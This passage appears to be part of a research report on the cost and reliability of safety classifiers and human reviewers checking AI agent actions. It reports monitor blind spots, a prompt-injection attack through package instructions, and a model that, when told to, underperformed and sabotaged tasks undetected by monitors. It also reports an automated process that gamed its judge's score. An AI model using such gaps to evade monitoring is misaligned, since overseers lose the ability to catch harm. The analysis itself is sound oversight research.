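| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs caught | 934 | 830 |
| Harmful outputs missed | 66 | 170 |
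| Acceptable outputs blocked | 8,415 | 396 |
| Share of flags that are right | 10% | 68% |

The first stage alone would meet the limit of 100 misses, but the full system would not. If either the system or a reviewer can stop an output, reviewers with 80% recall would have to read about 51,500 randomly chosen outputs a day for the full system to meet the limit. Anthropic accepted the extra misses to avoid interrupting users. An operator with a different aim might keep the first stage's flags and handle them another way.

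The second stage could recover some misses if it also received cases that the first stage narrowly approved. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a design that passes on every case scoring within a set margin of the threshold. A wider margin sends more cases to the slower second stage and lowers the miss rate. On four of five datasets, however, tripling the margin changed the F1 score by only a few thousandths, so the second stage does not always add much. No margin helps with a harmful output that the first stage confidently approves, because the stronger classifier receives only what the first stage passes on, as *Exstill* (2026) notes of such systems in general.

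### The uncertainty that 52 cases leave

A miss rate of 17% on 52 cases means nine misses. The 95% confidence interval for that rate, calculated by Wilson's method for proportions, runs from about 9% to 30%. If the true rate is 9%, the operator in the worked example could meet the 10% limit without any review. If it is 30%, reviewers with 80% recall would have to read about 83,000 outputs a day.

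The first stage's 6.6% corresponds to between three and four misses, with an interval of roughly 2% to 18%. Although the two intervals overlap, the second stage certainly increased misses, because it can only withdraw flags. The size of the increase is uncertain. The false-alarm rate is known much more precisely, because 0.4% of 10,000 actions gives an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%.

These intervals account only for random sampling error. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Quadrupling the number of cases collected this way would roughly halve the width of the intervals, but the sample would still exclude those actions.

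### OpenAI's test of Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. It needs approval to act outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a second agent that grants or refuses this approval instead of the user. They published these results in April 2026:

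| What OpenAI measured | Type of case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to leave the sandbox | Real internal traffic | 99.1% approved |
| Overeager actions | Synthetic | 90.3% caught |
| Actions caused by planted instructions | Synthetic | 99.3% caught |
| Hard set of MonitoringBench | Benchmark | 96.1% caught |

Only the approval rate comes from real traffic, and it measures how often Auto-review interrupts work, not how much harm it stops. OpenAI compared Auto-review's decisions with requests that users had approved, so the 0.9% it refused are false alarms only if those users were right to approve them. The recall figures don't come from dangerous actions in ordinary use, which OpenAI says are too rare in its internal traffic to cover the range of threats.

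Recall also depends on which actions are counted. The 99.3% figure covers running remote code, stealing secrets and uploading data. Adding destructive deletions and data tampering lowers it to 90.2%, although OpenAI says that most of the extra misses were not serious and that its researchers often agreed with the approvals.

For MonitoringBench, OpenAI counts a run as caught if Auto-review would reject any action in it. If a run contained ten harmful actions and Auto-review had an independent 28% chance of catching each one, it would still catch 96% of such runs. That may be good enough if the first rejection stops the run before serious damage, but an operator can't use the per-run catch rate as recall per action. Auto-review's 9.7% miss rate on synthetic overeager actions also doesn't show that it is better than auto mode, which missed 17% of real ones.

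### How much computing a check needs

Operators can also raise recall by letting a classifier work longer on each case. Trębacz and colleagues (2025) took bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, and varied how many tokens a newer reviewer could use to find them. The newer reviewer caught a large share of the serious bugs even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code. Using more tokens mainly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate.

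Recall was lower on code written by Codex than on code written by people at every budget, and it fell faster as the budget shrank. An operator who measures a low-budget reviewer on human-written code will therefore overestimate how well it checks a model's work. The same underlying model wrote and reviewed the Codex code, so shared blind spots may explain the difference, but the experiment did not isolate a cause. The test also included only bugs that people already knew about, so it could not show whether a larger budget helps a reviewer find new ones.

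*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a harder test, run in November 2026. The test used 55 faulty code changes that had passed a benchmark's tests but failed stricter checks, and 35 correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the faulty changes at low effort, 47% at medium and 45% at high, and it wrongly rejected two of the correct changes at every setting. More effort therefore caught more faulty changes without adding false alarms, but nearly all of the gain came between low and medium.

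In the study, going from low to high effort multiplied the cost of an Opus review by 2.7 and cut misses by about a third. At that rate, halving the misses would multiply the cost by about six, well above the factor of two needed for a mix of review and classification to be cheapest. But the evidence is weak. For 32 of the 55 faulty changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked, and without those changes the study could no longer show that high effort beat low. Two of its three authors also work for a company whose product uses AI code review.

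### What a check costs to run

Anthropic's redesigned safety classifiers add about 1% to computing costs, but prices per check are easier to use in the worked example. The table applies figures from Beno and from Shen and colleagues, along with the example's invented price for a human review, to 100,000 checks a day.

| Check | Cost per check | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | $0.00022 | $22 |
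| Jev 1.14 | $0.00046 | $46 |
| OpenAI's Decisions API | $0.0014 | $140 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 reviewing code, high effort | $0.0078 | $780 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 reviewing code, medium effort | $0.095 | $9,460 |
| Two-minute human review | $1 | $100,000 |

The decision models checked single actions, while the Claude models checked whole code changes, which would take a person much longer than two minutes to review. Even so, running any of these classifiers on everything costs less than a tenth as much as full human review. The price per check is therefore unlikely to be the reason to keep human reviewers. The more important costs are building the classifier, labelling its test cases and handling its errors.

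Speed can matter more than price when an agent has to wait for approval. Jev's median response took 0.12 seconds, while a system described below, which runs each command before approving it, took 3.2 seconds. Checks can still be expensive when they read everything a very active agent does. OpenAI says that monitoring all tool use by GPT-6 Astra's external users carries a "significant compute cost" but gives no amount. Anthropic stopped charging most subscribers for auto mode's overhead in August 2026, but this did not reduce the computing required.

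### Mistaking a general request for consent

A classifier can identify an action as dangerous and still approve it because it wrongly infers that the user agreed. Anthropic found this error in most of the auto mode misses it examined. In one example, a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and Claude tried to overwrite the change's history on a shared server. The classifier detected the overwriting but treated the general request as permission. In other cases, it treated approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of the new one. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

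*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests with a clear purpose but a vague target, scope or level of risk. Among the 160 actions that the classifier evaluated, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. It was therefore slightly more likely to block a safe action than an unsafe one, and making it stricter or more lenient would only have traded one kind of error for the other. The requests were designed as a stress test, so these rates don't describe ordinary use, but they show that a classifier with few false alarms on routine work can be no better than chance when consent is unclear.

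An operator can look for this failure by reading the classifier's reasons for approving risky actions and counting how many rely on a message that names neither the action nor its target. Inconsistent decisions are another warning sign. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a test in which a classifier labelled ten ambiguous tools and ten clear ones ten times each. It gave five of the ambiguous tools different action labels in different runs, but gave each clear one the same label every time. The classifier's stated confidence was less useful, since only three of 120 tools scored low enough for the system to ask the user. Repeating a sample of decisions may therefore reveal ambiguous cases that a confidence threshold would miss.

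### Test cases that differ from real traffic

Recall measured on one set of cases can be far from recall on another, because each set contains a different mix of easy and hard cases. Auto mode's miss rate varies more than tenfold between tests:

| Test cases | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands planted in a study with 1,053 paid testers | 11% |
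| 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Unsafe actions after deliberately vague requests | 70.3% |

Anthropic changed the classifier during the tests, which ran from March to August 2026, so some of the variation may come from those changes. But the 5.7% and 17% figures come from the same version. If the operator in the worked example relied on the synthetic cases, the classifier would seem good enough to replace review entirely.

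Test cases are especially likely to overstate a classifier's performance when its developer writes them. The developer of the rule-based check, or "gate", in *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) wrote its first test cases and changed the check after seeing which ones it failed. To find out how much this had distorted the results, the developer had an AI system write new cases from the published policy, without seeing the check or any earlier results. The paper concludes that zeros in its results measured "the gate's own vocabulary, not its coverage".

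Even new cases from the same process can be harder. With the improved rules, Jev missed 1.8% of violations in Beno's main test and 4.4% in 16 new scenarios written later. A model may also have seen the answers to public benchmarks in training. Shen and colleagues found that Opus could reproduce 67% of the relevant lines in official fixes after reading only the bug report. Reviews that relied on memorized fixes accepted more of the faulty changes than other reviews did, perhaps because the changes in those reviews were harder to judge.

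A large gap between a classifier's results on two test sets is the clearest sign that neither set represents real traffic. Another sign is a live flag rate far from what the test results imply. The operator can't determine the true miss rate from either sign and needs an audit sample to measure it.

### Actions that never reach the classifier

A classifier cannot catch problems in outputs it does not examine. In auto mode, searches and file reads skip the classifier because they change nothing. Edits to files inside the user's project also skip it, on the reasoning that users can review them later with version control. In Ji and colleagues' test, such edits made up 36.8% of the actions that changed something. Agents sometimes made a dangerous change by editing a file when the usual command was unavailable. Counting these edits raises the share of unsafe actions missed from 70.3% to 81.0%.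 Auto-review has a similar gap because it never examines actions inside the sandbox.

A classifier can also receive the action but lack the information needed to judge it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) gives the example of a standard command that normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. In one project, a file redefines the command so that it deletes the source code, and a classifier that reads only the command cannot distinguish this case from the normal one.

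Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks with harm hidden in this way and a harmless twin for each, with the same request and command. Auto mode, running with a different model as its classifier, let 62.7% of the dangerous tasks end in harm. That fell to 6.9% when they replaced auto mode with a check that runs each command in a sandbox, reports its effects to the same model and undoes the command if the model rejects it. In their own test system, a model that read the full conversation but not the effects blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, compared with 1.0% when it had the effects report. The check cannot undo effects outside the sandbox, and malicious code might behave differently while under test.

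Paying for a better model doesn't make up for missing information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested how well three models could tell whether factual claims matched a source document. The models' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. Each model's score was the average of its recall and the share of correct claims it left alone, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Beno found a similar effect when he cut long actions short. Ten of the models he tested each fell from 100% recall to 65.2%, although this test included only 20 actions.

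These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that auto mode's classifier did worse when it saw more of the conversation. The results probably differ because of what the extra text contained. Kumar and colleagues found that using only the most relevant 11% of a document kept 98% of the recall achieved with the whole document, while placing the document among ten irrelevant ones reduced recall by two to five points. Wu and colleagues' effects reports were about 99% shorter than the full record of what a command did. So a classifier needs the facts that separate harmful from acceptable cases, and a longer transcript may not contain them.

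An operator can detect this failure by counting all actions that change something and checking what share reached the classifier. If that share falls, recall on the actions that still reach it can look stable while total recall declines. Pairs of cases like Wu and colleagues' twins can reveal missing information, because a classifier that gives both cases the same answer lacks what it needs to tell them apart.

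### Inputs and models that adapt to the check

Once a classifier's decisions have consequences, people and AI systems may change their behaviour to get past it, even without malice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automated system that repeatedly rewrote an AI judge's instructions to bring its ratings of software closer to those of experts. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then produced no usable ratings, and the program that recorded them silently entered 3 out of 5 for everything. Because 3 was close to the experts' average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken instructions.

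A flaw in a classifier affects ordinary traffic at a steady rate, but a process that searches for better scores will find the flaw and exploit it repeatedly. Recall measured earlier then overstates current recall. Wahi's account is a field report on small test sets, not a controlled experiment, but OpenAI's code-review team had the same concern. They trained separate models to grade code during training and to review it afterwards, partly because a model that learns to satisfy its grader may also become harder to review.

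Attackers adapt deliberately, and OpenAI's testers found cases in which Auto-review could be misled into approving actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee of security. A failed attack is weak evidence of a strong classifier if the attacker was not trying to beat that system. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to plant instructions succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. However, the testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and the attacks succeeded against the newest models only 0.09% of the time on average even with auto mode's protections turned off. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce less than one success on average, so the result shows little about what auto mode adds. The programmer Willison (2026) has asked for more independent confirmation.

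Two signs of adaptation are scores that improve while an independent measure stays flat, and repeated attempts at a blocked action in slightly different forms. Wahi also plants test cases that no honest system can pass, so a perfect score on them shows that something has bypassed the test.

### Reasoning that becomes less informative

Some classifiers read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. They can catch a harmful plan early, but only if the model writes the plan down. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating details. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests undetected and sometimes carried out sabotage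 tasks without alerting the company's internal monitors.

OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors. It found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in its reasoning, and in other tests Astra broke safety and security rules less often than its predecessor. The results therefore show that an unchanged monitor's recall on an older model may not apply to a newer one, but not that Astra conceals harmful plans in normal use. OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak wrote that monitoring of this kind "has no good substitute now", The Stack reported.

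According to the system card quoted by Gizmodo, telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. An operator can run the same comparison on its own tasks, and can also check whether a monitor that reads both reasoning and actions still catches more than one that reads only actions. If that advantage shrinks with a new model, the reasoning has become less useful. Auto mode's classifier avoids this problem because it never reads Claude's reasoning, but it cannot catch a harmful plan behind actions that look innocent.

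### Repairing a classifier

None of these failures has to be permanent, because developers can retrain a classifier or give it better information. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and that Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it held unsaved work. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

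Among these unseen attacks, the repaired classifier caught about half of the ones the old classifier had missed, but let through about 2% of the ones it had caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Those rates include attacks Anthropic used to make the repairs, so the result on unseen attacks is better evidence that the improvement was general. Because a repair can create new misses, as it did here, a retest should also include cases the classifier already handled.

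If these rates applied to the worked example, the repair would remove the need for about 20,800 reviews a day, because it would lower the miss rate from 12%, which is over the limit, to 7%, which is within it. But Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, and the attacks were more malicious than anything it expects Claude to do unprompted. The retest does not show whether the classifier became better at judging consent in ordinary sessions.

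Wahi's team spent six rounds rewriting an AI judge's scoring guide to bring its ratings closer to those of experts, but the improvement levelled off, and the only reliable gain came from changing the order in which the judge had to write the parts of its answer. The most successful repairs described here gave the classifier information it had lacked, such as the effects of a command or the boundaries of a rule. An operator should therefore look at why a classifier missed each case before paying for a larger model. The operator also needs to test any repair on cases the developer has not seen, because the cases used to make it can't measure how well it works on new ones.

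## Testing people and classifiers on the same outputs

The miss-rate formula holds only if the classifier's errors and the reviewers' errors are independent. Testing each separately can't show this, so an operator has to give both the same outputs and record which problems each one caught. Anthropic published a comparison of this kind in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers.

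### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment, approving or refusing Claude's requests for permission. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text of the request had changed.

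The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, and those who had already answered 50 or more requests blocked it about 5% of the time. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% compares different people. Testers who approve requests without reading them also reach 50 requests sooner, which could explain part of the difference unless the vendor randomized the command's position. Even the group that did best missed about five in six dangerous commands.

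### What the testers added

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other two counts follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 137 (14.6%) of the 937 commands that the classifier caught, but only six (5.2%) of the 116 that it missed. If either the testers or the classifier could stop a command, adding the testers would have raised recall from 89.0% to 89.6%.

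If the errors had been independent, testers would have caught 13.6% of the classifier's 116 misses, or about 16 commands. They caught only 6. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 2% to 11%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the shortfall, and the commands that the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch.

Because of that difference, the operator in the worked example could wrongly conclude that the system meets the 10% limit. With a classifier like this one and reviewers like these reading everything, the formula gives a miss rate of 9.5%, but the actual rate in the study was 10.4%. At 1,000 harmful outputs a day, the classifier would miss 110. The reviewers would find about six of those by reading 100,000 outputs, or roughly one for every 17,500 reviews.

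The same people would have done far more damage under flag-then-review, releasing 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier flagged and reducing total recall to 13.0%. Real reviewers would probably do better, because they would know from the flag that something may be wrong, and the testers had no such warning.

Willison accepts that people who must repeatedly approve requests stop reading them, but he points out that auto mode still misses 11% of the dangerous commands. He also describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. The instructions for a software package tell the agent to run a program that fetches model files before testing, and that program steals the user's data. A person who reads the request sees the same harmless-looking name as the classifier and also lacks the information needed to object, so adding human review doesn't help. A check that reports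 a command's effects, like the one Wu and colleagues built, has a better chance of catching the attack.

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The design also favours the classifier, because testers had no code of their own to lose, and a developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. The figure of 13.6% is therefore weak evidence of how well people review in general. Only a large error would change the conclusion about what they add, though. Even if people working on their own projects caught five times as many of the classifier's misses, total recall would rise only to 91.8%.

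Anthropic did not report how often the classifier or the testers blocked harmless commands in this study. In the March test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, which suggests that it did not reach 89% recall here by blocking nearly everything. But the March test used an earlier version of the classifier and different traffic.

Anthropic supports the experiment with data from ordinary use, where people approve 97% of permission requests. This rate doesn't measure how carefully people read, since even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 1% were harmful. The rejection rate for plans that Claude presents for approval is more informative. Users reject 39% of them. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people engage with a decision when it is infrequent and clearly matters to their project.

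Many users have also chosen to review fewer commands. As of June 2026, 62% had either turned permission checks off at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. If dangerous commands were spread evenly across sessions, reviewers who catch 13.6% of the ones they see would catch only about 10% of the total.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that allow such use of their data, and had a model grade each one on how severe any harmful action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Severity ranged from reversible changes to a local file to the irreversible leak of a company's entire source code. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode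 contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The share was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

These percentages cover only flagged sessions. If Anthropic's systems flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be more common in auto mode overall. Users also chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In addition, the grader was a model. If it overlooks the same harms as the classifier, the auto mode figure omits them, while the manual figure still includes harms that a person let through and a model recognises. The field data agree with the experiment but could not establish the result on their own.

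### Why Anthropic still recommends human review

Despite these results, Anthropic advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when they involve high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that serve real customers. The advice is consistent with the study if the harm is large enough. In the worked example, a reviewer who finds 5.2% of the classifier's misses needs about 17,500 readings to stop one harmful output, which costs about $17,500 at $1 per reading. That would be a waste of money if a typical harm cost $500, but worthwhile if it cost $100,000, as the loss of a production database easily might.

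A developer checking one production change is also doing a different task from a tester clicking through dozens of requests. The study did not measure recall for that kind of review, but the 39% rejection rate for plans is a hint that it may be much higher than 13.6%. An operator who keeps human reviewers for high-stakes actions should measure their recall on those actions rather than rely on the study's figure or the reviewers' average.

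### Recall on the classifier's misses

For either-can-stop, h in the coverage formula should be the reviewers' recall on the harmful outputs that the classifier misses, rather than on all harmful outputs. The worked example has so far put recall on the missed outputs at 80%. If it were 40%, reviewers could still have 80% recall overall, because the classifier catches 80% of the harmful outputs and they would only need to find 90% of those. An ordinary test of the reviewers would give the same result as before, but the coverage they need would change sharply.

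| Classifier recall | Coverage needed at 80% recall on its misses | Coverage needed at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | Not achievable (15% missed with full review) |
| 80% | 62.5% | Not achievable (12% missed with full review) |
| 85% | 41.7% | 83.3% |
| 88% | 20.8% | 41.7% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% |

With the 80% classifier, no amount of review meets the standard, because reviewers who read all 100,000 outputs would find 80 of the 200 outputs it missed and leave 120. The classifier now needs at least 83.3% recall for reviewers to be able to meet the standard. With 85% recall, the operator needs 83,333 reviews a day instead of 41,667.

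At the example's prices, shared errors favour less human review. The mix of an 85% classifier and human review, previously the cheapest option, now costs $98,333 a day, while the 90% classifier alone still costs $60,000. The mix is cheaper only if a review costs less than about $0.54. When reviewers are bad at finding what a classifier misses, the operator usually gains more from improving the classifier, or from giving reviewers information the classifier lacks, than from adding reviews.

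Under flag-then-review, the relevant figure is the reviewers' recall on what the classifier catches, which is higher when reviewers and classifier share errors. If the classifier's recall is 80% and reviewers confirm 90% of its correct flags, total recall is 72%, compared with 64% if their errors were independent. An operator therefore needs both halves of the two-by-two table and has to fill it in again after each repair to the classifier, because a better classifier misses different and probably harder cases.

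### Agreement can hide shared errors

Operators often justify replacing reviewers with a classifier by showing how often the two agree, but agreement is a poor measure of how much harm both miss. In the worked example, suppose the classifier has 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and reviewers read everything with 80% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate. If their errors are independent, they agree on 96.7% of outputs and both miss 4% of the harm. If reviewers catch only 40% of the classifier's misses, agreement rises slightly to 96.9%, while the share of harm both miss triples to 12%. Most of the agreement is on acceptable outputs, and harmful outputs that both miss also count as agreement.

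A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other and still not be a faithful substitute. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) had 47 business experts grade six models' answers to 413 management problems, then had another model, DeepSeek v4-Pro, do the same grading. The correlation between pairs of experts was 0.34 to 0.43, depending on the grading method (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). Between the model and individual experts, it was 0.47 to 0.51. But the model gave the best system 4.54 out of 5, compared with the experts' 4.14, and the worst 2.72, compared with their 3.04. Arnal and colleagues attribute the higher correlation to this wider spread of scores. They tested only one model as a judge, but the result shows why an operator should compare the decisions that matter and not just the correlation.

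Safety judgements are particularly difficult. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared 11 models with human labels on 20 datasets and found some of the lowest agreement on toxicity and safety. On one set of safety labels, GPT-4o agreed with people less often than expected by chance. This was partly because models of that generation often declined to give a verdict and the researchers substituted random ones, so current models may do better. Individual people also agreed only weakly with the pooled human verdict on the same data. The researchers add that people and models can agree because they share a bias, in which case the human labels need checking too.

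### Using a second model instead of a person

If reviewers add so little, an operator might replace them with a second classifier. Its value, like theirs, depends on the share of the first classifier's misses that it catches, and there is good evidence that language models tend to make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same developer agreed more on their errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even after allowing for shared developers.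 In the first collection, sharing a developer added about two percentage points to the rate of agreement, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added more than five.

This measure covers only questions that both models get wrong. A classifier that labels outputs acceptable or harmful has just one way to be wrong about each, so an operator needs to know how often the second classifier errs when the first one does. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, come closer to this with a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy:

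similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the simplest version of the measure, two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors were independent, two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. Goel and colleagues refine the measure by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability that each model assigns to each answer.

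Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models were more similar to each other, which makes the models an operator would most want as independent checks the least independent. The researchers also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

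Both papers date from 2025 and rely mainly on multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how often two current classifiers miss the same dangerous action. Goel and colleagues also say they have not established that similarity causes the bias. But later tests with panels of model judges also suggest that models tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges labelled 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent errors would probably have produced fewer than one such item. Even a rule that acts on a single dissenting judge would get those 51 wrong.

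The paper converts the overlap into an effective number of independent judges, where k is the number of judges and r the average correlation between the errors of any two:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better figure of 3.5 for ten open-weight judges, so unanimity among them is about as strong evidence as agreement between three or four independent judges. Using judges from different model families, with different prompt styles or from different training runs did not remove the shared errors.

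A second classifier can still be worthwhile because it costs so little to run. Added to the classifier with 85% recall, it has to catch only 50 of the 150 harmful outputs the first one misses to meet the limit, and even a fairly similar model might catch that third. If the second check cost $10,000 a day, the two together would cost $25,000, less than half the price of the cheapest mix with human review. However, its false alarms add to the first one's. The operator also has to use labelled cases to measure what share of the misses it catches, because comparing the two classifiers' results won't reveal harmful outputs that both miss.

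### When a person and an AI beat the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people, AI systems and pairs of the two on many tasks outside oversight. Differences are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 but worse than the better member alone by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, pairs did better than people alone by 0.46, and when the AI was better, pairs did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

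In two tasks from one of the experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time. People working alone identified 81% of bird pictures correctly, and 90% with the AI's help. They scored only 55% alone at spotting fake hotel reviews, and 69% with the AI's help, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at deciding when to overrule it.

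Newer AI has not removed the shortfall, although the evidence is mixed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely different set of papers, and found that human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better member by 0.35. Only 54 experiments measured the AI alone, and leaving out eight outliers reduced the shortfall to 0.20. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, with small human audits. The researchers warn that models from different families may make similar errors, which is a concern here because they used a Claude model to audit the work of GPT models.

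In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. That person could overrule the AI even when it was right, as a reviewer can under flag-then-review. Under either-can-stop, a reviewer cannot lower recall, but a weak one still adds false alarms and wage costs. The experiments are therefore evidence against letting reviewers overrule a classifier that is better than they are, but they are less informative about reviewers who can only add objections.

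Some pairs of a person and an AI outperform either one alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a person who made the final stock orders with advice from a language model scored about 10% higher on average than the better of the two working alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied a task much closer to oversight, checking facts in AI outputs. They got better results by using the AI's confidence to combine its ratings with human ones than by relying on either alone. Giving people an AI assistant also helped, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

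An AI's confidence helps people combine its judgements with their own only if it is lower when the AI is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity Improves AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested this with several AI advisers, each right 66% of the time. People with an adviser were more likely to do better than they or the adviser did alone when the adviser's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. An operator comparing two classifiers with equal recall therefore has a reason to prefer the one whose uncertain cases contain more of its errors.

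*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) states that for people and AI together to outperform either alone, they must make different errors and the system must have a way to exploit the difference. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, argue mathematically that when the correlation between the two members' errors is above a certain threshold, no rule based on answers and confidence can beat the better member. Their simple formula for that threshold is exact only when both members are little better than guessing, so it is no use for a classifier with 89% recall.

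A low correlation does not show that reviewers are useful, either. In Anthropic's study, the correlation between the testers' misses and the classifier's was only 0.09, but the two catch rates were so far apart that it could not have exceeded 0.14 even if testers had caught none of the commands the classifier missed. The count of six out of 116 is much easier to interpret, and operators need it to decide how many reviewers to keep.

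## How reviewers change when classifiers take over part of the work

Anthropic's testers caught 5.2% of the commands its classifier missed, but that figure holds only for the conditions of the study. People may review differently when harmful outputs become rarer, when they know a classifier has already checked the outputs, when they have more to read, or when they get less practice. A new classifier can change all of these at once, so an operator can't assume that reviewers' recall will stay at the level measured beforehand.

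### What a change in reviewers' recall costs

In the worked example, replacing a classifier that has 80% recall with one that has 85% cuts the necessary review from 62,500 outputs a day to 41,667. This assumes that reviewers still catch 80% of the harmful outputs they read that the classifier missed. If reviewers' recall changes with the classifier, the saving at the same prices changes as follows.

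| Reviewers' recall after the change | Reviews a day | Reviews saved per point of classifier recall | Total daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 37,037 | 5,093 | $52,037 |
| 80% | 41,667 | 4,167 | $56,667 |
| 70% | 47,619 | 2,976 | $62,619 |
| 60% | 55,556 | 1,389 | $70,556 |

If reviewers' recall falls to 70%, the mix costs more than the $60,000 classifier that needs no review. At 60%, it costs slightly more than the old mix, so the operator saves no money by upgrading to the better classifier. At about 53%, the upgrade would not reduce the number of reviews.

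For small changes, the rate of exchange gains a second term:

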